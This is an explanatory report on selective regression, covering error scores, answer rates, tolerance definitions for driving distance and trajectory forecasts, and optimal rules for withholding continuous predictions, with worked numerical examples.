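# Selective regression and predicting error size for continuous model outputs

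## Continuous predictions and the option to withhold them

Selective regression is regression in which the model may withhold its prediction for some inputs. In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, the price of a house or a patient's medical costs next year. A selective model gives a number for most inputs, but gives none when its error seems likely to be large. Users then have to rely on a person, another instrument or a cautious default.

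A neural network in a car might use a forward-facing camera to estimate, from each video frame, the distance in metres to the car ahead. In daylight, with that car 15 metres away, the estimate might be off by 20 or 30 centimetres. On a wet night, with the car ahead at 70 metres, it might be off by several metres, but an ordinary network still outputs a number. Many systems output many numbers at once. A depth map gives a distance for every pixel of an image, so a frame of 640 by 480 pixels yields 307,200 predictions, each with its own error. A trajectory forecast gives the positions of a car or pedestrian over the next few seconds, and a single bad position can spoil the whole path.

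### Why a classifier's rule does not carry over

The idea of withholding an answer came from classification, where a model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) counts two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derives an optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule in its modern form. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty c. If the most likely category has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers when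 it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Chow's rule needs a probability that the output is right, and a distance estimate does not have a useful one. If the network outputs 23.7 metres and the true distance is 24.1, the output is wrong, but so is nearly every output the network will ever produce, because distance is continuous and the chance of matching it exactly is practically zero. Chow's rule would therefore reject everything. One solution is to count errors beyond some tolerance as failures, which turns the problem back into a yes-or-no question. The other is to estimate how large the error is likely to be. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, arguing that without a discrete class decision, the relevant quantity is the expected error.

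Researchers were slow to extend the reject option from classification to regression. In *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) wrote that it was "only scarcely and anecdotally mentioned" for regression, more than fifty years after Chow's first paper. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) found much the same in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*. The field has grown since, but Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, still call it "comparatively unexplored" next to its classification counterpart. As a result, regression took much of its vocabulary unchanged from classification, and not all of it fits well.

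### Error score, answer rate and selective risk

A selective regressor has two parts. The predictor f is the ordinary model, which takes an input x (here a camera frame) and returns a number f(x) (here a distance). The error score s(x) is a second number for the same input, and a higher score means a larger expected error. The system outputs f(x) if s(x) is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise withholds it. This rule is called the reject option.

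The definition does not specify how to compute the score. It may be an extra output of the network or the disagreement among several separately trained networks. It need not depend on the prediction. Inácio and colleagues compute theirs from the recent history of a time series, so their system can reject a case before running the forecasting model.

Two quantities then describe how the system performs. The answer rate is the share of inputs for which it gives a prediction. The selective risk is the average error over the accepted predictions:

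selective risk = (sum of errors over inputs with s(x) ≤ τ) ÷ (number of inputs with s(x) ≤ τ)

"Error" here can be the absolute error in metres or its square. Most of the theory uses the square, which is easier to handle algebraically and gives large errors much more weight. Apart from this choice, coverage and selective risk are defined the same way for classifiers and regressors, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) gives one set of definitions for both. Neither number means much without the other. A distance estimator that makes predictions only when the car ahead is stationary, close and in full sun could have a tiny selective risk and still be useless on the road.

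Most papers use "coverage" for the answer rate, but the literature on prediction intervals uses it for the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. A distance estimator with "90% coverage" might therefore answer on 90% of frames, or give ranges that contain the true distance 90% of the time, and a system can easily have one property without the other. Rubi and Katz point out the clash and always specify which meaning they intend. This report uses "answer rate" for the first quantity and "interval coverage" for the second. Denis and colleagues report the rejection rate, which is one minus the answer rate, and many papers replace the error score with a confidence function, which is high when a prediction is safe.

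### Ten predictions and a moving threshold

Ten invented frames from the distance camera, sorted from lowest to highest error score, show how these quantities interact. The score here is a rough estimate of the error in metres.

| Frame | Predicted distance (m) | True distance (m) | Absolute error (m) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.2 | 12.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 18.5 | 18.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
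| C | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 24.0 | 24.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| E | 31.5 | 29.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| F | 35.0 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| G | 42.0 | 40.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| H | 48.0 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| I | 61.0 | 65.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| J | 70.0 | 78.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Tightening the threshold removes frames from the bottom of the table upwards:

| Threshold | Answer rate | Selective risk, absolute error (m) | Selective risk, squared error (m²) |
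|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1.85 | 8.82 |
| 5.0 | 90% | 1.17 | 2.68 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 2.3 | 70% | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Withholding frame J alone cuts the average squared error by more than two thirds, because its 8-metre miss accounts for 64 of the 88 square metres of squared error in the whole set. The average absolute error falls by a smaller proportion, though still a large one. After that the improvement is uneven. Selective risk rises when the answer rate drops from 80% to 70%, because this withholds frame H, which has a high score but an error of only half a metre. Frame E has a low score but an error of 2 metres, so it stays in and raises the average until the threshold falls below 1.1.

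The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate for every possible threshold. Two reference lines help in reading it. If the system withheld frames at random, the average error would stay at about 1.85 metres whatever the answer rate. If it withheld the frames with the largest true errors, the average error would be 0.40 metres at an answer rate of 50%, compared with 0.70 metres for the invented score. This perfect sorting, known as the oracle, needs the true distances, so it can't be used on the road, but it shows the best that any score could do with this predictor. At an answer rate of 80%, the invented score matches the oracle because the two worst frames have the two highest scores.

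Real scores differ widely in how much of that distance they cover. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared several on 69 tabular datasets from fields including finance, health care and the natural sciences. They used the same standard predictor throughout, an ensemble of decision trees. Their best score was the variance of errors simulated by refitting the model on many resampled copies of the training data. Using it to withhold predictions for half of the inputs lowered the mean squared error by about 45% on average. A simpler score, from a second model trained to predict the first model's squared errors on the same training data, lowered it by about 11%. Some of this gap arises because the simpler method often answered far fewer inputs than requested, and Pugnana and colleagues counted every such run as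 no improvement.

Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025), describes two common ways to choose the threshold. The designer can fix the selective risk and look for the highest answer rate that respects it, or fix the answer rate and make the selective risk as low as possible. To reach an answer rate of 80%, the designer can compute the error score on a batch of fresh camera frames and set the threshold at the value that 80% of them stay under, without measuring any true distances. Denis and colleagues use unlabelled data in this way, and prove that the average gap between the requested and actual rates shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs. Meeting a target for the selective risk requires frames with known distances, because the calculation uses the errors themselves.

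### Two sources of error

What should an error score try to estimate? For squared error the answer has two parts, and a few lines of algebra separate them. Fix one input x, a particular blurry frame. Many different road scenes could have produced it, with different true distances. Call the true distance Y, its average over those scenes m(x), and the spread of Y around that average the conditional variance σ²(x), which is the mean of (Y − m(x))². The model's error splits into two pieces:

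Y − f(x) = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − f(x))

Now square both sides and average over the scenes. The product of the two pieces drops out, because m(x) − f(x) is a fixed number for this frame and Y − m(x) averages to zero. What remains is

E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = (f(x) − m(x))² + σ²(x)

where the left side is the expected squared error at x. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the gap between the model's output and the best single answer that anyone could give for that frame. If the scenes behind the frame average 40 metres with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the network outputs 42, the expected squared error is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25, a typical error of 2.5 metres. A perfect network would output 40 and still be off by 1.5 metres in a typical case.

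The conditional variance is the irreducible error. For example, with a single camera, a car 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 34 metres fills the same angle of view as a car 2 metres wide at 40 metres. If the frame is too blurred to tell a small car from a large one, no amount of training will let the model tell the two distances apart. The error is irreducible only for a given choice of input x. Adding a radar reading to x would probably make the conditional variance much smaller.

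The squared bias is the avoidable error, which a better-trained model would remove. It tends to be large where the training data were sparse. If a network was trained on few frames with fog, or few with cars towing trailers, its predictions on such frames may be far from m(x) even when the image contains all the information needed. Pugnana and colleagues divide this error further into a systematic bias of the model and a variance that comes from training on one particular sample of data. Many papers call the irreducible kind aleatoric uncertainty and the avoidable kind epistemic uncertainty. Ruggieri and Pugnana match each kind with a type of rejection, ambiguity rejection for inputs whose outcome is noisy and novelty rejection for inputs unlike the training data.

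If a predictor always returned m(x), only the conditional variance would be left, and the best rejection rule for squared error would be a threshold on that variance. Trained networks also make avoidable error, which is what El-Yaniv and Wiener address in their regression paper. Their score is a bound on how far a fitted linear model might be, at a given input, from the best linear model, and they reject the inputs where the bound is largest. They fitted models on only 30 training examples and tested them on 200. On all five datasets for which they show results, the average error fell as the answer rate went down. The score gave a lower error than distance to the nearest training example on four of the five, and about the same error on the fifth. A linear model fitted on 30 examples is still likely to be far from the best one, so it makes sense that a score for avoidable error alone does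 well there. The score would help little with the two cars of different widths, where the model may already be as good as it can get.

A single observed error is not enough to tell which part it came from. The 8-metre error on frame J might come from an ambiguous image, or from an easy image of a kind missing from the training set. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to brake on that estimate, since the expected squared error is the sum of the two parts. It does matter to the engineer, because more training data can fix the missing kind of image, but only a better sensor can fix the ambiguity.

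## When a continuous error counts as a failure

Selective risk counts every error according to its size. Many users of a distance estimate care instead about whether the error was big enough to cause trouble. A tolerance is the error size above which a prediction counts as a failure.

Researchers have set the tolerance using fixed distances, ratios, one-sided limits, limits that grow with speed, and tests of whether the error changes what the machine does. Each of these methods accepts some errors that matter or counts some that don't as failures.

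### A car that brakes at 48 metres

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its software gives the command to brake when the estimated distance falls to 48 metres. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds later, after the car has covered 10 metres. It then slows at 6 m/s² over another 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres, so it needs about 43.3 metres to stop. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calls the gap between the trigger distance and the stopping distance the buffer distance, which is 4.7 metres here.

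If the network overestimates the distance by 4 metres, the obstacle is really 44 metres away when the brakes get the command, and the car stops with 0.7 metres to spare. With an overestimate of 6 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s, and with 10 metres, at 8 m/s (29 km/h). If the network underestimates the distance by 10 metres, the car brakes early and stops almost 15 metres short. When the obstacle is 100 metres away, a 10-metre error in either direction does no harm, because 90 and 110 metres are both well above the 48-metre braking threshold and the software correctly doesn't brake.

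The natural rule for this car is a one-sided tolerance, under which a prediction fails if

estimated distance − true distance > 4.7 m.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) treats overestimates of distance as a grave safety concern that needs a strict upper bound, whereas underestimates reduce the vehicle's performance but do not affect direct collision avoidance. The bound lets engineers plan for the largest possible error. For example, if the overestimate can never exceed 10 metres, a trigger distance of 53.3 metres is always enough. Conditional variance ignores the direction of an error, so it is a poor score for a tolerance that depends on direction.

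Under a one-sided rule, a network that always outputs 5 metres never fails, even though it would keep the car from moving. Underestimates can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for a phantom obstacle may get hit from behind. It therefore makes sense to add a second, looser limit for underestimates. For the obstacle at 100 metres, an estimate would trigger the brakes only if it were at least 52 metres too short.

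The 4.7-metre buffer also applies at only one speed. At 15 m/s the car stops in about 26 metres, which leaves a buffer of almost 22. At 22 m/s it needs 51 metres and crashes even with a perfect estimate, unless the trigger distance increases with speed.

### Fixed tolerances and tolerances that depend on speed

The best-known fixed tolerance comes from trajectory forecasting. Forecasting models usually output several candidate paths for each road user, because a car approaching a junction might turn or go straight on. *LANet* (2025) uses the official rule of Argoverse 2, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. Under this rule, a forecast is a miss if none of its candidate paths ends within 2.0 metres of where the road user ended up.

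The rule is simple and makes results easy to compare across papers, but a fixed 2-metre limit is lenient for slow road users and strict for fast ones. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and covers 1.8 metres in three seconds, a forecast that had them standing still passes. A car at 30 m/s covers 240 metres in eight seconds, so a forecast that gets its average speed wrong by 1% ends 2.4 metres off and fails. The rule also ignores direction, although a 1.9-metre error to the side can put a car across the lane marking and the same error along the lane rarely matters. Because only one candidate path has to be close, a forecast can pass on the path it rated least likely, even if the planner prepared for another.

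The paper that introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), rejects a single threshold for these reasons. It sets separate limits across and along the road user's initial heading, and both limits grow with the forecast horizon:

- 3 seconds ahead: 1 m across, 2 m along
- 5 seconds ahead: 1.8 m across, 3.6 m along
- 8 seconds ahead: 3 m across, 6 m along

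Both limits are then multiplied by a speed factor, which is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s, 1 above 11 m/s, and rises linearly in between. At three seconds, the limits for the pedestrian at the kerb are now 0.5 metres across and 1 metre along, so the forecast that they would stand still is a miss.

This rule also has weak spots. The speed factor uses the car's speed at the moment of the forecast, so a car waiting at a red light gets the halved limits, which allow an error of 3 metres along the road at eight seconds. If the light turns green at once and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels 64 metres in those eight seconds, and a forecast that has it start one second late ends 15 metres short. At high speeds, the limit across the road is 3 metres, which is close to the width of a lane, although the paper's stated reason for a separate limit was to catch forecasts in the wrong lane.

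*FJMP* (2022) reports its main Argoverse 2 results under the miss rule from another dataset, INTERACTION. That rule allows 1 metre of error sideways and an amount along the road that depends on speed. The stated reason for using it is that it accounts for the road user's velocity. Miss rates under this rule can't be compared with those under Argoverse 2's official rule, even on the same scenes.

### Relative tolerances

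Depth maps cover everything from a nearby kerb to a distant building, so depth researchers mostly use ratios. A pixel with predicted depth p and true depth g counts as correct if

max(p/g, g/p) < 1.25,

which means that p lies between 0.8 and 1.25 times g. At 2 metres this allows 1.6 to 2.5 metres, and at 80 metres it allows 64 to 100.

The braking car shows that the test can be too lenient at the long end of that range. A network that overestimates every distance by 24% passes at every pixel. When its estimate falls to 48 metres, the obstacle is 38.7 metres away, and the car hits it at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). The test can also be too lenient at the short end. A robot arm reaching for a cup half a metre away would miss it if the estimate were 60 centimetres, but that estimate passes because the ratio is only 1.2.

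A relative error therefore has to be converted to metres at the distance where the decision is made. *UniMetric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that estimates the overall scale of a reconstructed scene from the plausible heights of familiar objects such as cars and doors. In a controlled test on four datasets, with exact relative heights, the average scale error was 4.5% to 7.2% with one object sighting per video and 1.1% to 2.2% with up to 50. At 48 metres, a 7.2% error is 3.5 metres, most of the braking car's buffer, while a 2.2% error is about 1 metre.

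### Errors that change the decision

The car does not need the distance for its own sake. It needs to know whether to brake. If π is the rule that turns an estimate into an action, a prediction ŷ of a true value y fails when

π(ŷ) ≠ π(y).

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a braking controller with three actions. The controller calculates the deceleration needed to stop before an object in the car's path. Below 1.0 m/s² the car carries on, from 1.0 it slows down, and from 3.5 it brakes hard. Ignoring any delay, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a deceleration of 400 ÷ (2 × distance). For an object 70 metres away that is 2.9 m/s², and an error of 10 metres either way gives 2.5 or 3.3, so the action stays the same. For an object 58 metres away the car needs 3.4 m/s², but an estimate of 56 metres raises this to 3.6, so an error of only 2 metres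 makes the car brake hard instead of slowing gently.

Their system uses this to save computation. It analyses the whole camera image at low resolution, then processes at high resolution only the places where an unseen object would change the action or where a detected object is responsible for the action. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

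Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested the idea under tighter control, in an 8-by-8 grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The planner relies on a model that predicts 12 numbers. Six of them matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions. Wang and colleagues added noise to these groups so that two models had nearly the same total error (0.151 and 0.152). The model with noise on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, and the one with noise mostly on the relevant numbers in 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Success stayed flat while noise on the relevant numbers was under about half a grid cell, because the planner rounds positions to whole cells. Above that, success collapsed.

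A driving model showed a similar result. *SpaceDrive* (2025) describes a planner built on a vision-language model that uses estimated depth. Adding 5% depth errors at inference time left its average planning error at 1.80. The depth errors could still have mattered in a few frames without showing up in the average.

Under a decision-based definition, changing the planner changes which errors count. Pham Cong and colleagues saw this when they switched to a controller for curved paths. When their system kept checking the places that mattered to the straight-path controller, agreement on the Argoverse 2 data was 94.6%. It rose to 97.5% with places chosen for the new controller. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models could reverse when the task changed. They knew in advance which numbers mattered, but reported a negative result when they had to estimate this from a learned model,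 as an engineer would. A small error that crosses a threshold also counts as a failure even when the consequences hardly differ, as with 3.4 and 3.6 m/s².

### Pixels, objects, paths and braking episodes

A tolerance also needs a unit, the thing that passes or fails. In a 640 by 480 depth map from a typical lens, a car 70 metres ahead fills roughly 140 of the 307,200 pixels. The map could place that car 30 metres too far away and still have 99.9% of its pixels within tolerance.

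Real errors fall unevenly across a scene. In *MapAnything*, Carnot, Kunze and colleagues (2025) compared several depth models with laser-scanner measurements for 20 street images. The largest version of UniDepth was off by 6.5 metres on average, but its average error was 1.5 metres on flat surfaces such as roads and 15.1 metres on objects. The sample is small, but a gap that wide suggests that the average error over all pixels is a poor way to judge a depth map when the objects are what matters.

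For a forecast path, failure might be judged at the endpoint or over the whole path. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) uses the largest error at any moment, so a path that goes round the wrong side of a traffic island but ends in the right place is a miss, though it would be a hit under the endpoint rule. A forecaster might also withhold only the unreliable part of a path. For interacting road users, the Waymo paper counts a joint forecast as a miss if the forecast for any one of them misses. Its strongest baseline for vehicles missed 25% of vehicles when it forecast each one separately and 66% of interacting pairs when it forecast them jointly. The pairs come from harder scenes, so the stricter rule explains only part of the difference.

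A single frame is usually too short a unit for counting braking failures. The car in the example takes 0.23 seconds to cross its 4.7-metre buffer, so a camera with 30 frames per second gives it about seven chances to brake in time. An overestimate causes a crash only if it persists through all of them. Pham Cong and colleagues therefore count episodes. A stretch of frames that requires braking is missed if the system never brakes during it, and a stretch of braking is false if nothing required it. On the nuScenes driving dataset, their low-resolution detector alone chose the same action as the high-resolution one in 92.7% of frames, but most frames require no braking. Only 31% of its braking episodes were necessary, compared with 61% for the high-resolution detector.

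### Failed images and wrong scale

*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines failure over a whole image. A model fails on an image when its depth estimates are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for fewer than half of the pixels. The study tested 11 recent models that estimate depth in metres from one photograph, using 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes from seven datasets. Seven of the models ran both with and without the camera's exact focal length, for 18 evaluations in total.

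They then counted failures again after multiplying each depth map by the single number that best matched it to the true depths. This removes errors in overall scale, where a model gets a room's shape right but makes the whole room too large or too small. The table shows five of the evaluations.

| Model | Camera data given | Failed images | Failed images after scale correction |
|---|---|---|---|
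| MoGe-3 | yes | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| MoGe-2 | yes | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| DepthVLM | yes | 20.4% | 2.7% |
| Metric3D-v2 | yes | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Depth Pro | no | 44.0% | 0.4% |

MoGe-3 had the lowest failure rate of the 18 and Depth Pro had the highest. After the correction, every evaluation except DepthVLM's had a failure rate of 0.4% or less. Pooled over all the evaluations, the correction removed 98.3% of the failures.

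The correction uses the true depths, so no system can apply it on the road, though a single known length in the scene could provide much of the same correction. Which failure count is right depends on the use. Software that blurs the background of a portrait needs only the shape of the scene, while a braking car needs distances in metres. Yang and colleagues similarly note that tests that fit the scale to the true depths cannot show whether the original prediction was in the right unit.

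The averages that depth papers usually report hide these failures. MoGe-3 got an average of 92.6% of pixels correct on KITTI and 92.7% on ETH3D, but it failed on 0.3% of the images in one dataset and 5.5% in the other. The failure criterion is also close to all-or-nothing. If the shape is perfect, overestimating the scale by 24% leaves every pixel correct, while overestimating it by 26% makes every pixel wrong. In practice, the criterion works much like a tolerance on the image's scale.

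The cut-off of half the pixels is arbitrary, so Jiang and colleagues also tried others. They counted 12,767 failures among 79,308 results when an image needed 30% of its pixels right to pass, and 18,805 when it needed 70%. In both cases most of the failed images had the right shape but the wrong scale. The uncertainty is also larger than it would be for the same number of unrelated images, because many come from the same few rooms and streets. The 95% interval for MoGe-3's 7.7% runs from 4.4% to 11.3%.

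For selective regression, the most useful finding may be that the models failed more often on images of empty scenes. In one dataset, a robot arm filmed the same tables from the same positions with and without objects on them. The models failed on average on 49% of the empty-table images and 30% of the matching images with objects on the table. An empty table or a blank wall gives few clues to its size. Models also tended to fail together. On images where at least six of the 11 failed, an average of 92% of the failing models erred in the same direction, so an error score based on disagreement between models would probably miss many of these cases.

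### Detecting a harmful forecast

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector around a decision-based definition of failure. It uses the cost a planner assigns to a situation, which is higher when the situation is worse or less safe. Suppose a neighbouring car is forecast to stay in its lane. If it turns into the self-driving car's lane, the cost goes up and the forecast was harmful. If it turns away, the forecast was just as wrong, but the cost goes down and nobody needs to react.

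The forecaster gives a probability distribution over the future paths of the other road users. Each path implies a cost, so the planner has a distribution of predicted costs for each moment. When that moment comes, the car can compute the actual cost. A p-quantile anomaly occurs when the actual cost falls in the top fraction p of the predicted costs. With p = 5%, this means the actual cost was higher than 95% of the predicted distribution.

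The exact distribution of costs has no formula, so the detector draws M sample costs from the forecast and sorts them. It raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as the sample in position M − n, counting from the lowest. With n = 0, the observed cost has to match or beat the highest sample. A false alarm then requires every sample to fall below the true cut-off for the top share p, which happens with probability (1 − p)^M. The general bounds follow the same reasoning:

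false alarms ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to n) C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i)

missed anomalies ≤ Σ (from i = n + 1 to M) C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i)

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. The two sums together cover every possible i, so they add up to 1 and only one of them can be small. With p = 5%, M = 59 and n = 0, the bound on false alarms is 4.8% and the bound on missed anomalies is 95.2%. With n = 6, the bounds are about 97.3% and 2.7%. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis, and their experiments support that explanation, since the detector kept both rates low at once.

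They tested it on 260 driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, which gave 2,568 forecasts. People labelled each forecast as harmful or not by looking at plots of the predicted and true paths, and only 3.5% were harmful. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful forecast gets a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector reached 0.946. Two statistical tests for a drop in performance reached 0.932 and 0.912, and an alarm based on the time left before a collision reached 0.864. A detector that looked only at how unlikely the true path was under the forecast reached 0.693, which fits the example of the car that turns away, because an unlikely path is often harmless.

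At its best setting, the detector raised false alarms on 8.4% of the harmless forecasts and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones. Because harmful forecasts were rare, these rates amount to about 208 false alarms and 83 correct ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms were false.

The bounds apply to p-quantile anomalies, which may not match the forecasts people consider harmful. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to keep missed anomalies below 5%, with p = 5%, it missed 13.9% of the forecasts that people had labelled harmful. It agreed best with the labels when it treated roughly the top 35% of costs as anomalous.

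The detector also needs the observed cost, which exists only once the other car has started to turn. It can alert the planner within 0.1 milliseconds of computing time that a forecast is going wrong, but it can't withhold the forecast beforehand. A reject option needs a score available at the moment of prediction. The cost-based definition could still supply labels for training such a score.

### Three failure rates

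Once each prediction counts as either a failure or a success, there are three easily confused ways to measure how often failures get through. Suppose 200 of 10,000 predictions are failures. The system withholds 1,000 predictions, including 150 failures, and accepts the other 9,000, including 50 failures.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among accepted predictions | 50 ÷ 9,000 | 0.56% | How often a prediction that the system gives is a failure |
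| Missed failures | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% | How often a failure gets past the reject option |
| Accepted failures among all predictions | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% | How often the system as a whole passes on a failure |

The 0.56% is the selective risk when each failure counts as 1 and every other prediction as 0. It is low mainly because only 2% of the original predictions were failures. Suppose fog raises the number of failures from 200 to 1,000, while the system continues to catch three quarters of them and withholds the same share of good predictions. The system still misses 25% of failures, but accepted failures rise to 2.5% of all predictions and about 3% of accepted ones.

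In a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, a team lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one for severity, how often it occurs, and how likely existing checks are to detect it. The detection rating needs the 25% of failures that are accepted, because it concerns what happens once a failure has occurred. The occurrence rating is based here on the 2% failure rate, and multiplying the two percentages gives the rate of accepted failures, 2% × 25% = 0.5%. Using 0.5% or 0.56% for the detection rating would count the rarity of failures twice and make a mediocre check look excellent. The team should also note the answer rate, here 90%, because a system that withholds every output misses no failures.

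False-alarm and miss rates can differ widely. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency-braking monitor in simulations of objects crossing the car's path. The monitor braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.12%) but failed to brake in 24.2% of the 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a collision. In separate simulations where the car ahead braked, the same monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

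The analysis rates each way of failing separately, so one overall figure is not enough. Suppose 120 of the 200 failures come from glare and the system catches all of them, while the other 80 come from a dirty lens and it catches 30. The system then misses 25% of all failures, but 62.5% of those caused by a dirty lens. With only 80 examples, the dirty-lens figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

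## Which predictions should be rejected

A rule for withholding predictions needs a penalty for errors, which grows with the size of the error, and a penalty for withholding, because a person then has to check the input or, for example, a self-driving car has to slow down. Once an engineer has set both penalties, they can calculate the best rule. For squared error, it withholds predictions for the inputs with the largest conditional variance.

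### A fixed cost for each rejection

Suppose every withheld distance costs the same amount c, measured in square metres to make it comparable with squared error. At a given input x, withholding the prediction costs c. Giving it costs, on average,

(f(x) − m(x))² + σ²(x),

which is the squared bias plus the conditional variance. The choice at one frame doesn't affect the cost at any other, so the system minimises its total cost by taking the cheaper option at every frame.

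The predictor f affects only the squared bias, which is never negative and equals zero when f(x) = m(x). Predicting the conditional mean is therefore best at every input, whatever the system rejects elsewhere. With that predictor, an answer costs σ²(x), so the best rule is to

give m(x) if σ²(x) ≤ c, and withhold it otherwise.

Denis and colleagues derive the rule in this way and show how it relates to Chow's rule. If the true value is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule rejects when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, which is exactly when the variance is above 0.16.

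If the penalty c for rejecting an input is 4 square metres, the user prefers an answer with a typical error of up to 2 metres to no answer. A perfect network should answer on the blurry frame, where the conditional variance is 2.25. A network that outputs 42 metres instead of the conditional mean of 40 has an expected squared error of 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so it should reject the frame. The best rule for an imperfect predictor compares c with the expected squared error, which includes the squared bias as well as the variance. More training could reduce the bias enough for the network to accept the frame.

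Cheng and colleagues prove that the same rule holds when the cost varies between inputs, with c(x) in place of c. Withholding a distance estimate on a motorway might force the car to brake in fast traffic, while in a car park the car can just stop, so motorway frames should have a higher cost and a more lenient threshold.

### A fixed share of rejections

Sometimes the number of rejections is limited. If a team can check 20% of inputs, the system can withhold that share of its predictions, and the aim is to minimize selective risk while answering the other 80%.

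When a system can reject 20% of inputs, the best predictor is still the conditional mean, and the best rule is again a threshold on the variance. Suppose the system accepts an input with variance 6 and rejects an equally common one with variance 3. Swapping them lowers the average error on accepted inputs without changing the share accepted. No such swap is left once every accepted input has a lower variance than every rejected one. The threshold is therefore the 80th percentile of σ²(x) over all inputs, and a fixed rejection cost equal to that percentile would give the same decisions.

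When the true mean and variance are known, lowering the answer rate cannot raise the selective risk, because it rejects the inputs with the largest expected error first. If the measured risk rises as the answer rate falls, as it did for the ten invented frames, the cause is an imperfect score or chance in a small sample.

A percentile threshold rejects exactly the intended share of inputs only if no large group of them has the same estimated variance. If 30% of frames had the same variance, a threshold would have to accept or reject all of them. Denis and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each estimated variance.

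Researchers disagree about whether it is more practical to set a cost for each rejection or a budget for the share of predictions rejected. Denis and colleagues argue that a cost is hard to interpret and controls neither the error nor the rejection rate, so the rejection rate can become arbitrarily large. Cheng and colleagues think users can state a cost more easily than a rejection rate. A budget suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, but it makes the system reject its quota even when nearly all the predictions are good.

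### Estimating the mean and the variance

In practice, both m(x) and σ²(x) are unknown. The plug-in method of Denis and colleagues replaces them with estimates, in three steps:

1. Fit a regression model to labelled data. This is the predictor.
2. Compute the predictor's squared error on each labelled example, and fit a second model that predicts this squared error from the input. Its output is the estimated variance.
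3. Run the second model on unlabelled inputs, and set the threshold at the value that the desired share of them stay under.

Either model can use any regression method. In a neural network, the second model can be an extra output of the first, called a variance head.

Denis and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible rule as both datasets grow, provided that the two models themselves converge to the true mean and variance. They also show what the mistakes cost along the way. With threshold λ, the extra cost compared with the best rule is the sum of two averages:

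- the squared gap (f(x) − m(x))² over the accepted inputs
- the distance |σ²(x) − λ| over the inputs where the system makes the wrong choice between accepting and rejecting

If the threshold is 4, wrongly accepting a frame with variance 4.1 adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and wrongly accepting one with variance 25 adds 21. The variance estimate therefore doesn't have to be precise everywhere, as long as it puts most inputs on the correct side of the threshold.

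Convergence can be slow. Nearest-neighbour models average the known values of the most similar training examples. For these models, the part of the bound that comes from the predictor shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of labelled examples and d is the number of input features. Halving this part takes about 11 times as much data with five features and 32 times as much with eight.

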